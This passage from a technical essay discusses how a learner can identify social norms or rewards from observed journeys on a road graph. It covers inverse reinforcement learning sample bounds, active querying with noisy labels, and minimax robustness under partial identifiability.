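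A learner can avoid committing to one rate by giving 70% and 99% equal prior weight and averaging the probability of all its observations over the two. This average is at least half the probability under the better-fitting rate. If the true rate is 70%, the learner needs about five extra trips as a result. Estimating the rate from data serves the same purpose, but it can't help when a road's natural popularity is unknown.

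### What researchers have proved for rewards

The sums above are for one map, and general results on how many demonstrations a learner needs mostly concern rewards. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's 2023 paper includes one for rewards that are weighted sums of d known features, where the absolute weights add up to at most 1. To be within ε of the demonstrator's performance with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough to have

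N = (32R² / ε²) · ln(2d / δ)

demonstrations, where R is the largest value of any feature. The demonstrations also have to be long enough. With ten features, R at 1, ε at 0.1 and δ at 0.05, the formula gives about 19,000 demonstrations of a little over 40 steps each. This number is sufficient and may be far more than necessary. It also guarantees only that the learner will perform well by the true reward in the environment where it watched. The reward it has learned may still be the wrong one.

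Halving ε in this formula quadruples the number of demonstrations. In *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) improve on this for entropy-regularised agents and linear rewards. They prove that with n demonstrations, the squared error in the weights and a measure of how far the learner's trajectories differ from the demonstrator's both fall in proportion to 1/n. Halving the trajectory measure therefore takes only about twice as many demonstrations. They also prove that no method can do much better on the weights when the dynamics are deterministic and the true reward is among the candidates.

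The error in this result is weighted by how strongly each feature affects the fit to behaviour. A combination of features that makes no difference to what the demonstrator does adds nothing to the error, so the error can shrink to zero even if the learner has learned nothing about that combination. If breaking a norm is one of the features, the result covers the norm's weight only to the extent that the norm affects the demonstrator's behaviour.

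Allowing for imperfect demonstrators need not make learning much slower. Lazzati and colleagues prove bounds on how many samples a learner needs to find out how the world works before it can judge which rewards fit. The bounds grow at the same rate whether the demonstrators are optimal or fall short of optimal by an amount within a known range. But when that range starts at zero, at least as many rewards fit as when the demonstrators are assumed to be optimal, so the demonstrations may rule out fewer of them.

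### New roads and new errands

The most direct way to break a tie is to watch people somewhere else, since more journeys from a would not help. Suppose that other travellers start from f and can reach d through b or through g. If five of them all go through g, their choices favour "never b" over "never go from a straight to b" by about 31 to 1, assuming 99% compliance.

Small differences between environments may be enough to identify the reward. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that, arbitrarily close to the original transition probabilities, there are two variants in which only the true reward, up to an added constant, gives the right behaviour in both. This is encouraging, but somebody has to find those variants, and a newcomer can't change the road layout itself, so it has to wait for roadworks or a flood to do so.

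New errands are easier to find, and they can also reduce the number of journeys the learner needs to observe. When road b is one of ten ways to reach a destination, the learner has to see 36 travellers avoid it, but when b is one of two, six are enough. A learner with limited time should therefore watch the people for whom the suspect road would be most useful.

Observing behaviour in more varied environments doesn't solve the problem Armstrong and Mindermann raise. According to work they cite, observing an optimal agent in a wide enough class of environments can resolve the ordinary ambiguity about its reward. But if the agent's errors are unrestricted, a perverse planner can account for its behaviour in each new environment as easily as in the old one. For example, the community that defies the norm "go through b" would avoid b on every map.

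### Asking instead of watching

A learner that can ask questions doesn't have to wait to observe a useful trajectory. Roy and Huang prove that their program ends with a rule equivalent to the true one if the true rule is among its candidates, the teacher is always right, and the search always finds a trajectory on which two candidates disagree when one exists. The program needs at most K − 1 questions beyond its initial examples, where K is the number of candidates that differ in meaning. If it may ask only about feasible trajectories, the same result holds for equivalence relative to the environment.

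The bound is of little practical use because K can be enormous, but most answers eliminate many candidates at once. For the largest formulas in the tests, the program considered up to 5.1 million candidates and needed an average of 21 labelled trajectories, including the ten it started with, and 32 in the worst run. If 5.1 million rules all differed in meaning, singling one out would take about 22 questions even if each answer halved the candidates. The program can need slightly fewer because many of its candidates are rewordings of one another.

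In the tests, the choice of question hardly affected how many labels the program needed, as long as it compared its hypothesis with every remaining candidate. On unrestricted trajectories, it needed 15.7 labels on average when it preferred questions that split the candidates evenly, which one would expect to be best, and 16.2 when it took the shortest formulas first.

The order mattered much more when, as a shortcut, the program compared its hypothesis with only three rivals at a time and stopped if none of them led to a question. With even splits, it found the right rule in all 100 runs on unrestricted trajectories and in 64 of 80 on feasible ones. When it started with the rivals that behaved most like its hypothesis, it succeeded in only 64 of 100 runs on unrestricted trajectories and 40 of 80 on feasible ones. These rivals were often rewordings of the hypothesis, so comparing them led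 to no question and the program stopped too soon.

Random checks are a poor substitute for chosen questions. Roy and Huang prove that if a fixed hypothesis is wrong on more than ln(1/δ)/P of trajectories, P random tests will expose it with probability at least 1 − δ. Sixty tests will therefore expose, with 95% confidence, any rule that is wrong more than 5% of the time. But among 135 wrong rules that the short cut had produced on feasible trajectories, 60 tests exposed only three and 300 tests exposed 21. The rest disagreed with the true rule on an estimated 0.2% of random trajectories at most. A newcomer that doesn't choose what it observes has the same problem. If two norms differ on only one trip in 500, perhaps one involving an ambulance, the newcomer could follow a community for months without seeing that trip.

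The learner can also ask about situations that can't happen and so can't be observed. On a map with only one road into b, for example, it can ask whether it would be all right to enter b by another road if there were one. People's answers to such questions may be less reliable than their behaviour, because they have never had to make the choice.

A single wrong label eliminates the true rule, because the program permanently discards every candidate that contradicts a label. Roy and Huang leave noisy labels and human users to future work. If a teacher gave the wrong answer 5% of the time, the true rule would survive 16 labels in only 44% of runs. Asking each question three times and taking the majority would raise this to 89% if the mistakes were independent, but the teacher would have to give 48 answers. A learner that lowered the odds of contradicted candidates instead of discarding them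 could recover from a wrong answer.

In the experiments, the program also received hints, such as whether a trajectory lacked something required. When it used hints to narrow its search, correct ones reduced the number of labels by up to 16%, but incorrect ones cut its success rate from 100% to between 54% and 74%, because it settled on a rule that fitted both the labels and the mistaken hint. Incorrect hints did no harm when the program used them only to decide which competing rules to compare first. This is a good reason to prefer priors that make some norms less probable to templates that exclude them, at least when the designer isn't sure those norms can be ruled out.

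The tests had one further advantage that a newcomer lacks. The program knew the size of the target formula to within one symbol.

### When a tie can be left alone

A learner doesn't have to resolve every tie before it acts. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, propose that it keep the whole set of rewards that fit the evidence and ask what it wants to use them for. For each option x and each reward r in the set, a loss L(r, x) measures how bad x would be if r were the true one. The learner picks the option with the smallest worst-case loss:

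min over x of max over r of L(r, x)

They call this minimum the uninformativeness of the evidence for that use. The tie doesn't matter if the minimum is small, but if it is large, the learner should collect more evidence or accept a weaker guarantee. Most existing methods instead choose one reward from the set arbitrarily and act as if it were true.

The same calculation works for norms. On the graph with two routes, the learner can't tell whether the norm is "from a, do not go straight to b" or "from a, go straight to c", but a trip through c satisfies both, so the uninformativeness is zero. Now suppose a flood closes c and a road through e opens. Suppose also that breaking the true norm is a loss of 1 and missing the trip is a loss of 0.4.

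| Option | Loss if the norm is "not to b" | Loss if the norm is "to c" | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go through b | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Go through e | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Stay at a | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The cautious learner stays at home. It knows exactly as much as before, but the uninformativeness has risen from zero to 0.4 because the learner now has to use that knowledge for a different purpose.

Whether caution is right here depends on the priors. Lazzati and Metelli consider the worst case because they assume that the learner has no probabilities for the rewards in its set, but a norm learner often has some. If it thinks the ban is 20 times as probable as the order, going through e has an expected loss of only 0.05, so it should go. The same is true whenever the order has a probability below 40%. A learner that always guards against the worst case will rarely act, since a large set of candidate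 norms usually includes one that forbids whatever it wants to do. But for a loss that nobody could make up for, such as an injury, guarding against the worst case seems better, because the odds between tied norms come from the prior alone.

The robust answer can also be one the learner knows is false. If the evidence leaves only two possible penalties for entering b, 2 and 10, then an estimate of 6 is off by 4 in either case, while an estimate of 2 or 10 could be off by 8. Lazzati and Metelli point out that the same can happen with whole reward functions. An estimate of 6 is sensible for planning a route but not for telling a passenger what the penalty is.

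Choosing between two logically equivalent formulas can never affect conduct, because they permit the same trajectories in every possible world, so the learner may as well keep the shorter one. Other rules permit the same behaviour only because of how the present world is arranged, as in the taxi example. If a colleague could pick up the passenger and hand them over halfway, a driver could make a delivery without a pickup, and the two rules would differ in what they permit. The same is true of the simulated cleaning robot's rules in a room with a broom. Norm weights that give the same route on one grid may also give different routes on another.

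Before acting in a new situation, a learner can look for an option permitted by every candidate norm it could not rule out. If there is one, the learner can take it without knowing which norm is in force. Otherwise, it can ask which norm applies.

The learner's role can change as well as its surroundings. As a traveller on the graph with two routes, it only has to avoid b. If it becomes a guard when the road through e opens, it has to decide whether to shout at people who use that road, so the tie now affects other people's journeys even though it never affected the learner's own.
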